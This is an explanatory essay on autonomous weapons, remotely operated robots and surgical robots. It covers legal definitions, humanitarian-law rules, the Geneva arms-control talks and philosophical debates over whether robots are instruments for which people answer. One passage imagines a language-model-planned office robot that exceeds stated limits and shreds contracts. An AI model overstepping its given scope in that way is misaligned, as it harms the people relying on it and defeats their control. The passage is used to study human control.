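# Robots as instruments under human control, and weapons that choose their own targets

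## Remotely operated, automatic and autonomous machines

Military robots are machines that do some of an armed force's work with nobody on board. They look for mines, patrol fences, carry supplies, film the enemy and sometimes attack. So far, a remote operator has decided when most armed robots fire, and at what. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, identifies, selects and engages targets (applies force to them, usually by firing at or striking them) without an operator's intervention once a person has activated it. States have discussed such weapons in Geneva since 2014 without agreeing on binding rules, partly because the vocabulary is confused. People use "drone", "robot", "automatic" and "autonomous" almost interchangeably, although the words describe different relations between a machine and the person responsible for it.

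A remotely operated machine does what a person at the controls makes it do. One example is the American MQ-1 Predator drone. Its crew sits in a command centre, possibly on another continent, watches video from the aircraft and launches its missiles. Because the crew chooses the target, nobody blames an attack on the wrong house on a choice made by the aircraft.

An automatic machine responds to an input by following a fixed procedure, and it cannot handle anything outside that procedure. SIPRI's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey of 381 military systems by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, gives the factory robotic arm as an example. An autonomous machine can adjust to variations in its surroundings and decide part of its own course of action. For example, a person sets the speed, altitude and purpose of a flight by the MQ-4C Triton,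 an American surveillance aircraft for long missions, and the aircraft's software plans the route.

Engineers have never agreed on where automatic ends and autonomous begins. Andrew Williams, a specialist quoted by SIPRI, reserves "autonomous" for a system that understands a higher-level intent and chooses among alternatives to serve it. Probably very few military systems of the time would have passed that test. The targeting software that SIPRI examined compared sensor data with a stored library of signatures and could not learn new ones in the field. Other experts treat autonomy as a matter of degree, a more complex form of automation. In 2012 the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, called defining levels of autonomy a waste of time and money. It said there are no fully autonomous systems, just as there are "no fully autonomous sailors, airmen, or marines".

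The landmine is a good reason not to rely on the engineers' scale when the subject is force. A mine is mechanically about as simple as a weapon gets. Yet *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), counts mines that explode on contact as rudimentary autonomous weapons, because they detect a person or a vehicle and go off without any further human act. The ICRC's test is what triggers the strike. In an autonomous weapon, something in the environment triggers it by matching a "target profile", which is the sensor pattern the weapon treats as a target, such as a radar signal or the shape of a tank. Either artificial intelligence or a pressure plate can do the matching.

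The person who activates an autonomous weapon does not know specifically who or what it will strike, nor precisely where or when, as the ICRC adviser Neil Davison explains in *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*. This is true of a soldier who lays a mine and of an officer who launches one of the more independent loitering munitions, flying bombs that circle over an area until their sensors find a match for a target. Governments still dispute the exact legal definition of these weapons, but most of the serious proposals are based on this lack of knowledge.

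### Autonomy belongs to a function

A machine can be autonomous at one job and wholly dependent on people for another, so SIPRI assessed autonomy separately in how a system moves, finds targets and fires. The Triton flies its own route, and its software can recognise certain types of object and zoom in on them, but it carries no weapon and sends the pictures to people. The Phalanx, a radar-directed gun that protects warships at close range, has no control over where it goes because it is mounted on the ship. In its automatic mode, though, it detects an incoming missile, works out from the missile's path and speed whether it threatens the ship, aims, and fires.

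Homing missiles fall in between. They steer themselves for all or the last part of their flight towards a target that a person picked before launch. The ICRC does not count them as autonomous weapons, because neither self-navigation nor locking on to a target a person has already chosen is enough to qualify. Its paper also excludes decision-support systems, which propose targets to people but do not fire.

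A single flight can combine these kinds of control. A pilot may fly a drone remotely for most of the flight but leave takeoff and landing to software, an arrangement for which one study cited by SIPRI found a lower accident rate. The drone may also fly itself back to base if the radio link fails. Calling such an aircraft "autonomous" therefore conveys almost nothing unless the speaker specifies which tasks it performs autonomously.

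SIPRI's counts from April 2017 support this. Of the 336 mobile systems in its collection, 277 had some autonomous function for moving, although much of this was following waypoints that an operator had entered. At least 154 systems had some autonomy in targeting. In 49 of these, the system could engage without a person's direct involvement. In another 50, the software found and tracked targets and an operator decided whether to fire. For 31 more, mostly air defences, SIPRI could not tell which was the case. The rest were almost all unarmed machines that passed target information to others. The collection relied on open sources and left out guided munitions such as cruise missiles and torpedoes, so it is a poor guide to the size of any arsenal, then or now. The finding that autonomy was more common in movement than in targeting is more believable than the totals. Self-navigation is comparatively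 easy in the air and at sea, where there are few obstacles, and navigation errors do not usually raise the legal and ethical questions that targeting errors do.

### In, on and out of the loop

Another common set of terms describes the person's part in an attack. The usual definitions come from *Losing Humanity*, a 2012 report by Human Rights Watch, a non-governmental organisation that campaigns against these weapons. With a person in the loop, the weapon applies force only on a human command. With a person on the loop, the weapon selects and engages targets by itself, and the attack goes ahead unless a supervisor who is watching overrides it. With the person out of the loop, the weapon selects targets and fires without any human input, and nobody can stop it.

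The same weapon can often operate in more than one of these modes. SIPRI found that air-defence systems generally have one mode in which the operator must approve every launch and another in which the system fires at whatever meets its preset criteria unless the operator aborts. For missile defences such as the American Patriot or Israel's Iron Dome, the choice of mode depends on how close and how serious the threat is. Aegis, the combat system on many US warships, can be used for attack as well as defence, but crews reserve its fully automatic mode for self-defence against anti-ship missiles.

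A human supervisor can veto an attack only if the weapon allows enough time. The British Rapier air-defence system takes six seconds from detecting a target to launching a missile, which leaves a supervisor a little time to object. Active protection systems, which shoot down rockets and missiles aimed at a tank, leave none. According to an analysis cited by SIPRI, a system that reacts in 300 milliseconds could stop a typical anti-tank missile only if it was fired from at least 400 metres away, while one that reacts in half a millisecond could stop a missile fired from 10 metres. These systems need such speed to protect the tank, but it means that the crew can only switch the system off and cannot stop a particular shot.

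Human Rights Watch applies the term "fully autonomous" to out-of-the-loop weapons, and also to on-the-loop weapons, which a human supervises and can override, when the supervision is so limited that it makes no difference. The Pentagon's 2012 policy uses a broader category. According to Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013), the American term "autonomous weapon system" covers every weapon that selects and engages targets by itself, including those that a human supervises. Under both definitions, a weapon can count as autonomous even if a human has a nominal veto.

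Having a person in the loop does not guarantee good judgement either. On 3 July 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a commercial airliner. By SIPRI's account the ship's Aegis system had detected the aircraft accurately and had shown that it was climbing and transmitting on a civilian frequency. Although the officers had this information, they were under stress and already convinced that a combat aircraft was descending to attack them, and they decided to fire. The loop terms are useful for locating a person in the process, but they do not cover what that person understands and has time to weigh.

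### From driven mines to armed drones

Weapons that go off by themselves are older than weapons that a person steers from afar. States agreed limits on automatic contact mines at sea in 1907, while remote control reached the battlefield in the Second World War, when German troops drove the Goliath, a small tracked vehicle full of explosive, towards its target by cable, and the Soviet army drove "teletanks" by radio. During the same war, Bell Laboratories and the Radiation Laboratory at MIT developed the Mark 56, which SIPRI describes as the first automatic air-defence system. The Soviet S-75 missile system followed in 1957, and from the 1970s navies mounted guns like the Phalanx to defend against missiles that were too fast for human gunners. By 2017 at least 89 countries owned automatic air defences of some kind. The Predator, a remotely piloted aircraft, was first used to collect intelligence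 and later carried missiles, and armed drones with distant pilots became an ordinary part of war. In April 2026 the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, claimed that his forces had taken a Russian position using only drones and ground robots.

For most of that history, the machines that fired on their own, apart from mines, fired at other machines. According to the ICRC, militaries still typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and almost always with an operator watching who can intervene. It is concerned about these practices loosening, with these weapons used against more kinds of targets, in more kinds of places, and with artificial intelligence in the targeting.

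### The law of attack, and who argues over it

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs conduct in armed conflict. Three of its rules on attacks often come up in discussions of autonomous weapons.

The rule of distinction requires the parties to a conflict to tell civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military objectives, and to attack only combatants and military objectives. It protects civilians except while they take a direct part in the fighting, and it protects soldiers who are wounded, sick or surrendering.

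The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Attackers must make this comparison before the attack, based on what they can reasonably foresee.

The rule of precautions requires constant care to spare civilians. This includes doing everything feasible to verify the target and choosing weapons and methods that keep civilian harm as low as possible. The rule also requires attackers to call off an attack when they learn that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

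All three duties fall on people. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, the treaty that sets them out, expressly addresses some of the precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The ICRC accepts that machines may carry out certain technical tasks, but holds that a human being must judge whether the attack is lawful and must answer for that judgement. A person using an autonomous weapon has to make that judgement when activating it, before anyone knows what it will strike.

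Governments debate autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that prohibits or restricts weapons whose effects are excessively cruel or indiscriminate. Its protocols cover weapons including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, and many governments would like to add one on autonomous weapons. The members decide by consensus, so a single state can hold up what the rest want. According to Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations*, 117 states parties agreed in November 2013 to hold a first meeting of experts the following May. After three years of informal meetings, the parties set up the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), in which delegations work on possible rules. The news outlet Anews reported that the CCW's review conference of November 2026 gave the group two more years and left open whether the result will be binding.

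The ICRC, a humanitarian organisation with a mandate to prevent suffering in armed conflict by promoting and strengthening IHL, has no vote in these talks. It advocates a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or target people, and restrict the rest. Its account of existing law is best read separately from its proposals for new law, because states that accept all three rules on attack still disagree about what limits on autonomous weapons follow from them.

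The disagreement is narrower than the phrase "killer robots" suggests. The treaty that the ICRC proposes would allow a supervised ship's gun that fires at missiles over empty sea. The expert group, which includes opponents of a treaty, affirmed in 2019 that human judgement is essential for using these weapons in compliance with international law. The open questions are which decisions about force people may leave to a machine and what a person must still do.

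## What it means for a robot to be an instrument

A common starting point for those questions is the idea that a robot is a tool, and that people answer for what they do with their tools. An instrument, in this sense, is a device whose purpose, use and stopping are up to a person who answers for what it does. That definition contains four conditions:

1. A person sets the machine's purpose.
2. The machine stays within the scope it has been given, meaning the tasks, the place, the time and the things it may act on.
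3. A person can stop it.
4. What it does counts as something its user did.

A hammer meets all four conditions so easily that they are hard to tell apart. The carpenter decides what to build, the hammer doesn't move by itself, it stops when the carpenter's arm stops, and nobody blames it for an injury. A robot can meet some of these conditions without meeting the others.

A user can set a robot's purpose without choosing every step, as when the Triton plans its own routes. Setting its scope is harder, because the limits the user has in mind may differ from those the machine can detect. A soldier may intend a mine for enemy troops, but it goes off under anyone heavy enough.

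The power to stop a machine need not include the power to undo everything it does. A rifle is plainly an instrument even though nobody can recall a bullet, because the shooter has just picked the target and very little can change before the bullet arrives. Being able to stop a machine matters more the longer it runs and the less its user knew at the start. It also matters what a person can stop. With a tank's active protection, a person can stop the whole system but not an individual shot.

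An engineer could check purpose, scope and stopping by examining a machine and how people use it. Whether the machine's acts count as the user's is a legal and moral judgement, and the main philosophical statements of the view largely defend that judgement.

### Servants, tools and products

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2010) put the view most bluntly in *Robots Should Be Slaves*. By "slaves" she meant "servants you own", and she held that a robot can be a servant without being a person. In her view, it is good to have servants as long as nobody is dehumanised, it is natural for people to own robots, and it is wrong to let people think their robots are persons. She later regretted using the word "slaves". In *Clones should not be slaves*, Bryson (2015) explained that she had taken for granted that humans cannot be slaves, and so had assumed the title would make clear that robots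 are not human. She came to think that nobody can use the word without invoking its human history, and she dropped the line from her talks.

Bryson's concern went back to the 1990s, when she worked at MIT on a humanoid robot. She told Eric Molinsky for his podcast episode *The Robot Uprising* that it was just a torso without arms and did not function. Well-educated colleagues still told her, unprompted, that unplugging it would be unethical. Bryson thought that people who see robots this way waste time and money on them and put blame in the wrong place.

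Bryson proposed assigning blame for robots as we do for other tools. The operator is normally blamed for damage and credited for benefits, but the manufacturer may be at fault if poor manufacturing caused a malfunction. She applied this rule to weapons at a time when the US government was funding research on battlefield robots that could make moral decisions, and some robotics professors suggested that robots might decide more ethically than humans in some situations. Bryson saw no technological reason to expect moral agency from an "autonomous mobile gun" when nobody expects it from a cash machine or a dishwasher. She compared blaming the robot to blaming the privates for the abuse at Abu Ghraib, the American military prison in Iraq, when ultimate responsibility lay with the chain of command.

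In September 2010 two British research councils, one for engineering and one for the arts and humanities, held a retreat on robotics, where Bryson and the other participants drafted five rules. The rules later appeared in a journal as *Principles of robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2017). The participants started from Isaac Asimov's three fictional laws, under which a robot may not injure a human being, must obey orders and must protect its own existence. They objected mainly that Asimov addressed his laws to robots, as if robots were people, so they addressed their own rules to those who design, sell and use robots. They called robots "multi-use tools" and humans the responsible agents, and they wanted anyone to be able to find out who is responsible for a given robot.

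The first EPSRC principle is that nobody should design a robot solely or primarily to kill or harm humans, "except in the interests of national security". Bryson (2016), in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics*, recalled that most of the group had pacifist leanings and would have liked to say simply that robots should not be usable as tools for killing. But armies already used robots as weapons, and the group came to believe that the document would lose its influence if it opened with a principle known to be false. The exception applies only to this principle about design, not to the one about responsibility, so a government may order a robot built to kill, but a person must still answer for what it does.

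The group also deleted a phrase that would have allowed owners to give their robots "self-defence" capabilities, such as built-in tasers against thieves. Its members knew that this went further than existing law. They reasoned that people will always value human safety above the safety of machines, however much an owner may want to protect an expensive one.

### The argument and its objections

The philosopher Deborah Johnson argued for a similar conclusion more carefully, in *Computer systems: Moral entities but not moral agents* (2006). Combined with Bryson's, her argument runs roughly as follows:

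1. People design robots, give them their goals and decide where to use them.
2. Only a being that can form its own intention to act can answer for an act, and robots cannot.
3. A person who acts by means of a tool is still the one who is acting.
4. So people, and never the robot, answer for what a robot does.

The claim that robots get their goals from people seems less secure for systems that keep learning after they leave the factory than for machines that run a fixed program. Johnson took up this problem with an imaginary program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers and plants a worm, a piece of malicious software, in each one. The program learns which way of breaking in works best on each kind of machine, and after a while neither its designer nor its user knows precisely how it does this. Johnson argued that this does not change who is responsible, because the program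 learns in the way its designer programmed it to learn, and the people who built and launched it were taking a risk with consequences they could not foresee.

Boden and colleagues similarly wrote that designers sometimes have to think ahead because a robot may learn, and that owners sometimes have to supervise users, as when a parent buys a robot for a child to play with. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* divides programs by whether they can modify the table that controls their behaviour. The designer bears full responsibility for a program that cannot, however independent it may look to a user. Programs that can modify the table are the difficult case.

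Johnson's reply works, but it changes what people are responsible for. Someone who lights fireworks in a dry field is to blame for the fire whichever way the wind blows, but has not chosen to burn down a particular barn. Similarly, if a machine that learns kills somebody, its user may be guilty of recklessness without having chosen the death in any sense. Some philosophers think this leaves a "responsibility gap", a harm for which it would be unfair to hold any person responsible because a machine's behaviour caused it.

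The claim that robots cannot form intentions depends on a standard philosophical account of action, which Johnson set out in five parts. The agent has an internal state made up of beliefs, desires and an intention to act. The agent behaves outwardly in some way. The internal state causes this behaviour, the behaviour has an effect, and the effect falls on someone it can help or harm. Johnson granted that computers meet every part except the first. A computer's internal workings can cause it to send a signal that turns off a life-support machine, for example, but the computer has no intention to act. Johnson traced this intention to human freedom. She imagined two men, John and Jack, with identical beliefs and desires about a woman called Mary. John shoots her and Jack does not. On Johnson's account, the difference is that John formed an intention to shoot.

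This is the weakest part of her case. Johnson admitted that human freedom is somewhat mysterious, and that we cannot know whether the unpredictability of some computer systems resembles it in the way that matters morally. That is a reason to be unsure whether a computer could be a moral agent, but she concluded that none ever can be. Prescott (2017), in *Robots are not just tools*, similarly objected that the British principles assume too easily that we know the limits of future systems.

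Two years before Johnson's paper, Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, proposed dropping the requirement of a mind. They counted something as an agent if it changes its state in response to a stimulus (interactivity), can also change its state without one (autonomy), and can change the rules by which its state changes (adaptability). Whether a system has these properties depends on the "level of abstraction", the observable features someone chooses to describe it by. One can define a threshold on those features, such as a maximum force on anybody the machine touches. An agent is morally good if all its actions respect the threshold, and evil if any action violates it. Animals, organisations and some software can be moral agents under this definition. A simple landmine presumably cannot, since it does nothing until somebody treads on it and never changes its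 own rules.

This threatens the instrument view less than it seems to, because Floridi and Sanders separated morality from responsibility. Their moral agents need not be responsible for anything. If a robot is "evil" in their sense, that may be a good reason to repair or scrap it, but somebody else still has to answer to the victims. An opponent of the instrument view needs a stronger claim. Sullins (2006) came closer to one in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, which argued that a robot can be a real moral agent without being a person. His requirements include that the robot is significantly autonomous from its programmers and operators, and that its behaviour can be explained only by ascribing to it some disposition or "intention" to do good or harm.

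Johnson regarded talk of a computer's mental states as metaphor. She thought that calling computers independent moral agents was both mistaken and dangerous, because it separates what the machine does from the people who made and deployed it, which discourages anyone from examining the design. Bryson, in *Patiency Is Not a Virtue*, tried to avoid the metaphysics. She argued that societies construct both their machines and their ethics, so the place of AI in society is not something we can discover. She concluded that we are obliged not to build AI to which we would have obligations. This turns a claim about what robots are into a rule for the people who build them. The rule can still apply if more turns out to be technically possible than we expected, but it protects the argument only while builders obey it.

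The remaining claim is that a person who acts with a tool is still the one acting. The philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek objected that artefacts are "active mediators" that help to shape what people perceive and do, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* explains. A search engine, for example, influences what its users see by how it orders results. If an officer's screen marks one vehicle in red, whoever designed the screen has helped to shape the officer's choice to attack it.

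Johnson could accept nearly all of this. She denied that artefacts are neutral, and she wanted moral scrutiny to cover the designer, the artefact and the user together. Her example was a child who steps on a landmine many years after a battle. Neither the designer nor the soldiers who laid the mine intended to kill that child, but their intentions explain why it was there and why it exploded. Brey (2014) likewise preferred to call artefacts "moral factors" rather than moral agents. The objection does show that "the user" is an incomplete answer to the question of whose act it was. Boden and colleagues allowed for this, noting that a designer and a user might share the fault if bad design and the user's modifications together caused a robot to malfunction. They suggested a register like the one for cars, so that an injured person would at least know where to start looking for whoever was responsible.

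Boddington (2016) raised a more practical objection in *EPSRC principles of robotics*. If humans are responsible and robots are not, every robot that takes over a person's job removes a responsible person from it. Bryson herself had described a small case of this. An unstaffed railway station usually works well, but when a train fails to make its scheduled stop at six on a Sunday morning, nobody is there to apologise or arrange a taxi to the airport. The railway company is still responsible, but that does not make up for the absence of a member of staff who could have noticed the problem and put it right.

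Even if all the objections fail, the argument establishes who should answer for a robot, not that the robot will behave as a tool. Johnson's mine kills someone nobody meant to kill, when nobody can stop it, and she still attributes the death to the people who designed and laid it. Bryson considers robots tools because people make and own them, whereas Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, make an AI system's status as a tool depend on effective human control. A machine can easily be a tool in Bryson's sense but not in theirs.

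### A dog, an autopilot and a robot that plans

A guard dog is a useful comparison because people have long kept animals for jobs that involve force. The owner sets the dog's purpose, which is to keep strangers out of the yard. But the dog also has its own fears and appetites, and it cannot reliably tell a burglar from a child fetching a ball. Training and a fence mostly keep it to its purpose, and a shouted command usually stops it. If it bites someone, most people would still expect the owner to answer for it. So we already hold people responsible for things they control imperfectly, and we often think they should have taken stronger precautions.

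A robot differs from a dog in that a manufacturer chose its sensors, software and limits, whereas breeders and trainers influence a dog without specifying how it works. Boden and colleagues considered both cars and dogs as models for registering robots, and thought the car was the better model. Cars in the UK had a registered keeper, while dogs at the time needed no registered owner.

An aircraft's autopilot meets the conditions much better than the dog. The pilot sets a heading and an altitude, the autopilot moves the control surfaces to hold them, and the pilot can disconnect it. Liu and Xu describe this as a change in the pilot's job, from operating the controls directly to setting boundaries. The autopilot makes many small adjustments that no person chose, but this does not seem to make it less of an instrument, because the adjustments all serve a result the pilot chose and hardly anybody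 cares which of them occur.

This suggests that a machine can be left to decide some details and still be an instrument, depending on which details they are. The person who launches a loitering munition also sets boundaries, such as an area and a type of target, and leaves the rest to the machine. But the rest includes who or what gets hit, which is the part somebody will have to answer for.

A robot whose actions are planned by a language model is harder to classify than any of these. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, which can include plans. If an office manager tells such a robot to clear out the storeroom by Friday, the model turns the request into a list of steps, and other software turns the steps into movements. The manager has set the purpose, but in ordinary words that leave many details unspecified. Boden and colleagues, objecting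 to Asimov, asked how a robot could understand all human orders when even people get confused about what instructions mean. The same question applies here, because a robot that shreds a box of old contracts may have done exactly what the manager said.

Scope is a separate problem, because the robot could also exceed limits that the manager had stated clearly. If the model does not reliably keep to such limits, the robot fails the scope condition, and clearer instructions will not help. An off-switch would help only if somebody was watching and recognised the mistake before the robot shredded the contracts.

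None of this makes the robot responsible. Depending on what went wrong, the manager, the employer or the manufacturer should answer for the contracts, and they may have to share the blame. If they knew the model tended to stray and used it anyway, Johnson's point about risk applies fully to them. But to keep the robot away from the contracts, somebody has to lock the filing cabinet, restrict what the robot can pick up, or use a machine that does less.

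## Robots under human authority in hospitals, police forces and armies

Hospitals, police forces and armies cannot lock away everything their robots might damage, so they rely on rules about who may give which orders. These rules suggest another argument for keeping robots as instruments, one that does not depend on whether a machine could ever form an intention.

Institutions can act only through people. A hospital operates on a patient through a surgeon it has authorised, and an army attacks when an authorised officer gives the order. This authority has limits, and a superior can ask for reasons, overrule an order or remove the person from the post. Institutions can grant dangerous powers largely because they can question the people who hold them and take the powers back. A machine cannot hold office on these terms because, although engineers can read its logs, switch it off and replace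 it, it has nothing to lose and no duty to explain its actions. So it may cut into a patient or use force only within an order that a named person has given and will answer for.

The claim that a machine cannot hold an office can be challenged. Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017), in *Medical robotics*, suggested that if robots ever perform surgery by themselves, the US Food and Drug Administration might certify the design while the medical profession licensed the robot, as it licenses human surgeons. The profession could presumably also withdraw the licence, which looks a lot like removing someone from a post. But withdrawing it would protect only later patients. The hospital would still have to name a person or organisation that anyone the robot had already injured could hold responsible.

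A more common objection is that drawing the line at robots seems arbitrary, because institutions already delegate to junior staff, dogs and automatic systems. Junior staff are different because they have duties of their own. A private soldier takes orders from almost everyone but still has a duty to refuse a clearly unlawful one, and a court can punish the soldier for obeying it. A police dog has no such duty. Its handler gives the command, stays close and is responsible for the bite. A ship's crew switches the Phalanx gun to automatic mode on the captain's authority, and the gun then fires only at targets that meet preset criteria. With the dog and the gun, the institution delegates a task but leaves the authority with a person.

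This reply is correct, but if the dog and the weapon count as acting within a person's order, that order can be quite broad. The handler does not choose exactly whom the dog bites, and the crew does not pick each missile. "Destroy any radar that switches on in this area before noon" would also qualify, because a named person gave the order. The institutional argument therefore excludes only a machine that acts on nobody's order, which hardly anyone proposes. It does not settle how much an order may leave open, which in practice depends heavily on where the machine works.

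### Surgery

Most surgical robots leave the surgeon in complete control. The best known is the da Vinci, made by the American company Intuitive Surgical. *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026) cites a company figure of about 3.15 million da Vinci procedures in 2025. The surgeon decides to operate, with the patient's consent, then sits at a console and moves a pair of handles. Instruments inside the patient copy the movements and stop when the surgeon's hands stop.

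Since 2015, the FDA has preferred the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices" to "surgical robots", to stress that the surgeon controls them directly and continuously. Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) explain in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* that, under this definition, the surgeon is entirely responsible for the safety of the procedure.

Some robots do more than copy. Yang and colleagues proposed six levels of autonomy for them:

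- Level 0: the robot follows the surgeon's commands, though it may scale the movements down.
- Level 1: the robot gives mechanical guidance, for example by limiting where an instrument can go, while the surgeon keeps continuous control.
- Level 2: the surgeon starts a specific task, such as a row of stitches in a place the surgeon has marked, and the robot does it while the surgeon watches and intervenes if necessary.
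- Level 3: the system works out possible strategies, a person selects or approves one, and the robot carries it out without close oversight.
- Level 4: the robot makes medical decisions under a qualified doctor's supervision, rather like a trainee surgeon.
- Level 5: the robot performs an entire operation and needs no human.

Yang and colleagues considered Level 5 science fiction. They thought that at Levels 1 to 4 the physician still has significant control, and the machine fills in varying amounts of detail.

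Lee and colleagues used a similar scale, starting at Level 1, to classify the 49 surgical robots they found among FDA clearances from 2015 to 2023. They put 42 at Level 1, four at Level 2, three at Level 3 and none higher. One of the Level 3 robots, the TSolution One, plans how to shape a patient's bone for a knee or hip operation, then mills the bone while the surgeon watches. With Level 2 and 3 robots, including this one, responsibility stays with the surgeon because the surgeon must review the plan first. Manufacturers have a commercial reason to like this arrangement, because a robot that made its own medical decisions might need the FDA's strictest form of approval. In a 2010 survey that Yang and colleagues cite, the average cost of bringing a device to market was about $94 million by that route, against $31 million by the usual one.

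*Surgery 4.0*, a paper on the future of operating rooms, instead puts bone-milling robots at Level 4, along with the lasers that reshape the eye, because a programmed sequence removes the tissue while the surgeon only supervises. This disagreement seems to come from confusing who does the cutting with who decides what to cut. An eye laser does all the cutting but makes no medical decision, so it doesn't meet Yang and colleagues' definition of Level 4. The decision matters more for responsibility. In this respect, a bone-milling robot is like a homing missile whose target a person has already picked.

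Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), a team from Johns Hopkins University and elsewhere, went further in *SRT-H* by having a da Vinci robot perform part of a gallbladder removal on organs taken from pigs. The robot had to clip and cut the tubes that connect the gallbladder to the rest of the body.

Two models controlled the robot. Every three seconds, a planning model used the latest camera images to produce an instruction in English, such as "grab gallbladder", or a correction, such as "move right arm to the right". A movement model turned the instruction into about two seconds of motion. According to the *SRT-H* project page, the team trained the system on about 18,000 demonstrations from more than 30 pig gallbladders. In some demonstrations, a person deliberately put the robot in a bad position, for example by missing a grasp, then showed it how to recover.

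The system completed the procedure on all eight gallbladders in the test, none of which it had seen in training, and Kim and colleagues describe it as operating "fully autonomously without human intervention". The robot made the surgical decisions itself, but *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary of the research, explains that it paused during its 17 steps so that people could load clips and change tools, as a surgical nurse normally would. Eight successes is also a small sample, since a robot that succeeded only 70 per cent of the time would get eight in a row about once in 17 tries. In a preliminary comparison the robot moved more smoothly than an expert surgeon but was about 41 per cent slower. The test used organs on a bench, which do not bleed or move with a patient's breathing.

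Yee and colleagues moved to live animals in 2026. They trained software on 849 recordings of surgeons using hand-held instruments to remove rabbits' appendixes or rehearse the removal. The software controlled two robot arms in operations on four other rabbits. Each time, the surgeon positioned the instruments, handed over control, pressed a key to select the stage of the operation, and could take control back at any moment. The software completed three of the four operations, including cutting through tissue with an electric current, in 15 to 34 seconds each. In the fourth, a safety limit on the joints of one arm halted the operation before the software had moved anything, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four rabbits survived the week of observation.

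The surgeon's keypress mattered because the team's program for recognising the stage of the operation from video agreed with the surgeon on only 24.6 per cent of the control steps. The team also put five conditions on the electric current, including closed jaws on the cutting instrument and a separate interlock for the operator. *The robotic PIANO*, a review of robotic surgery, recommends similar safeguards for every automated function, namely stated operating conditions, a handover plan, override rights and an accountable supervisor.

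A robot under a person's control can still respond late or move inaccurately. Liang, Thareja and colleagues (2026), in *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery*, had surgeons steer general-purpose humanoid robots through two gallbladder removals in live pigs. In bench tests, the robot's hand lagged about 156 milliseconds behind the operator's, slightly more than the 150 that earlier studies considered desirable. When the robot traced circles 80 millimetres across, the tip of the instrument strayed from the path by roughly 10 millimetres. The surgeons made every decision, but the robot carried them out less precisely than an ordinary surgical robot would have.

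### Police

Police forces mostly use robots to handle bombs and to look into places too dangerous for officers. On 7 July 2016 the Dallas police used one to kill Micah Johnson, an Army reservist who had shot five officers dead during a demonstration. Police had cornered him in a college building. They sent in a remotely operated robot carrying a pound of C4 and detonated the explosive near him. The Las Vegas Review-Journal (2018) reported that this was a first for a US police department, and that the police chief, David Brown, said he decided to do it because negotiations had failed.

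The chief authorised the killing and his officers carried it out. They could have stopped the robot at any point before the explosion, and they faced possible charges. Prosecutors took the case to a grand jury, a panel of citizens that decides whether to bring criminal charges. They must do this with all police shootings, according to CBS News' *Officers Who Killed Dallas Police Ambush Sniper Will Not Face Charges*. In January 2018 the grand jury declined to charge anyone. But the authorities withheld the transcripts of the negotiations and other evidence, as KERA News reported in *Dallas Officers Who Killed July 7 Gunman Face No Charges* (2018), so the public knew who had made the decision but could not check his main reason for it.

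Because the robot made no choices, any objection to the killing has to be about the use of force. Police officers who shoot someone often cite the immediate danger to their own lives. Officers who steer a robot from behind a wall cannot easily do that, although they can still cite the danger to others. Their distance from the danger may also give them more time to wait.

A 2021 California law, AB 481, required the state's police forces to list their "military" equipment and its uses (Symon, 2022, *SF Board of Supervisors Reverses Ruling On Police Using Robots*). On 29 November 2022, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 3 for a policy that allowed police to kill with robots in extreme circumstances. High-ranking officers would have had to authorise each use, according to the International Business Times. The police said they had no plans to arm the robots with guns but wanted to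 be able to put explosives on them (Newser, 2022).

A week later, after protests, the board unanimously banned the practice. Fortune's *San Francisco says actually, nevermind that plan to have killer robots patrol* (2022) mentions warnings about the "automation" of policing, although the policy covered only remotely operated robots. Many critics did not want the police to have another way to kill people, no matter who controlled the robots. The ban was "for now", as OPB put it in *San Francisco supervisors bar police robots from using deadly force for now* (2022). The board sent the matter back to a committee and could still allow lethal use in limited cases. AB 481 requires elected officials to approve a force's policy on such equipment and review it every year, so a police chief cannot create a general power to kill by robot without a public vote.

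### Armies

Armies use bomb-disposal robots much as police forces do. A technician drives the robot up to a suspected bomb, watches through its cameras and disables the device with the robot's arm or a jet of water. The team's leader authorises the attempt and is accountable for it. The robot stops when the technician releases the controls. If the radio fails, the team can often use a cable or wait.

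In Ukraine, soldiers also drive ground robots by remote control to carry supplies, fetch the wounded and sometimes fire machine guns. In December 2024, the Khartiia Brigade of Ukraine's National Guard said it had attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, with ground robots and drones and no infantry. An assault like this, or the one Zelenskyy announced in 2026, can keep the attacker's infantry out of the fighting and still involve many people, who steer the machines and fire their weapons from shelters farther back. A commander orders the attack, an operator aims and fires using a video feed, and both can be prosecuted if they break the law of war. The operator can stop firing at any time, and a gun that needs a human command also stops if jamming or a hill cuts the radio link. This protects bystanders but leaves the robot stuck in front of the enemy.

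Governments have been most explicit about human control of nuclear weapons. In the United States, only the president can order their use, and at least two officers must act together to launch a land-based missile. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France committed to keeping human control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. In November 2024 President Joe Biden and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was narrower because it left out the warnings and analysis a leader would rely on. Neither statement is legally binding, and outsiders would struggle to check whether a government was keeping to it.

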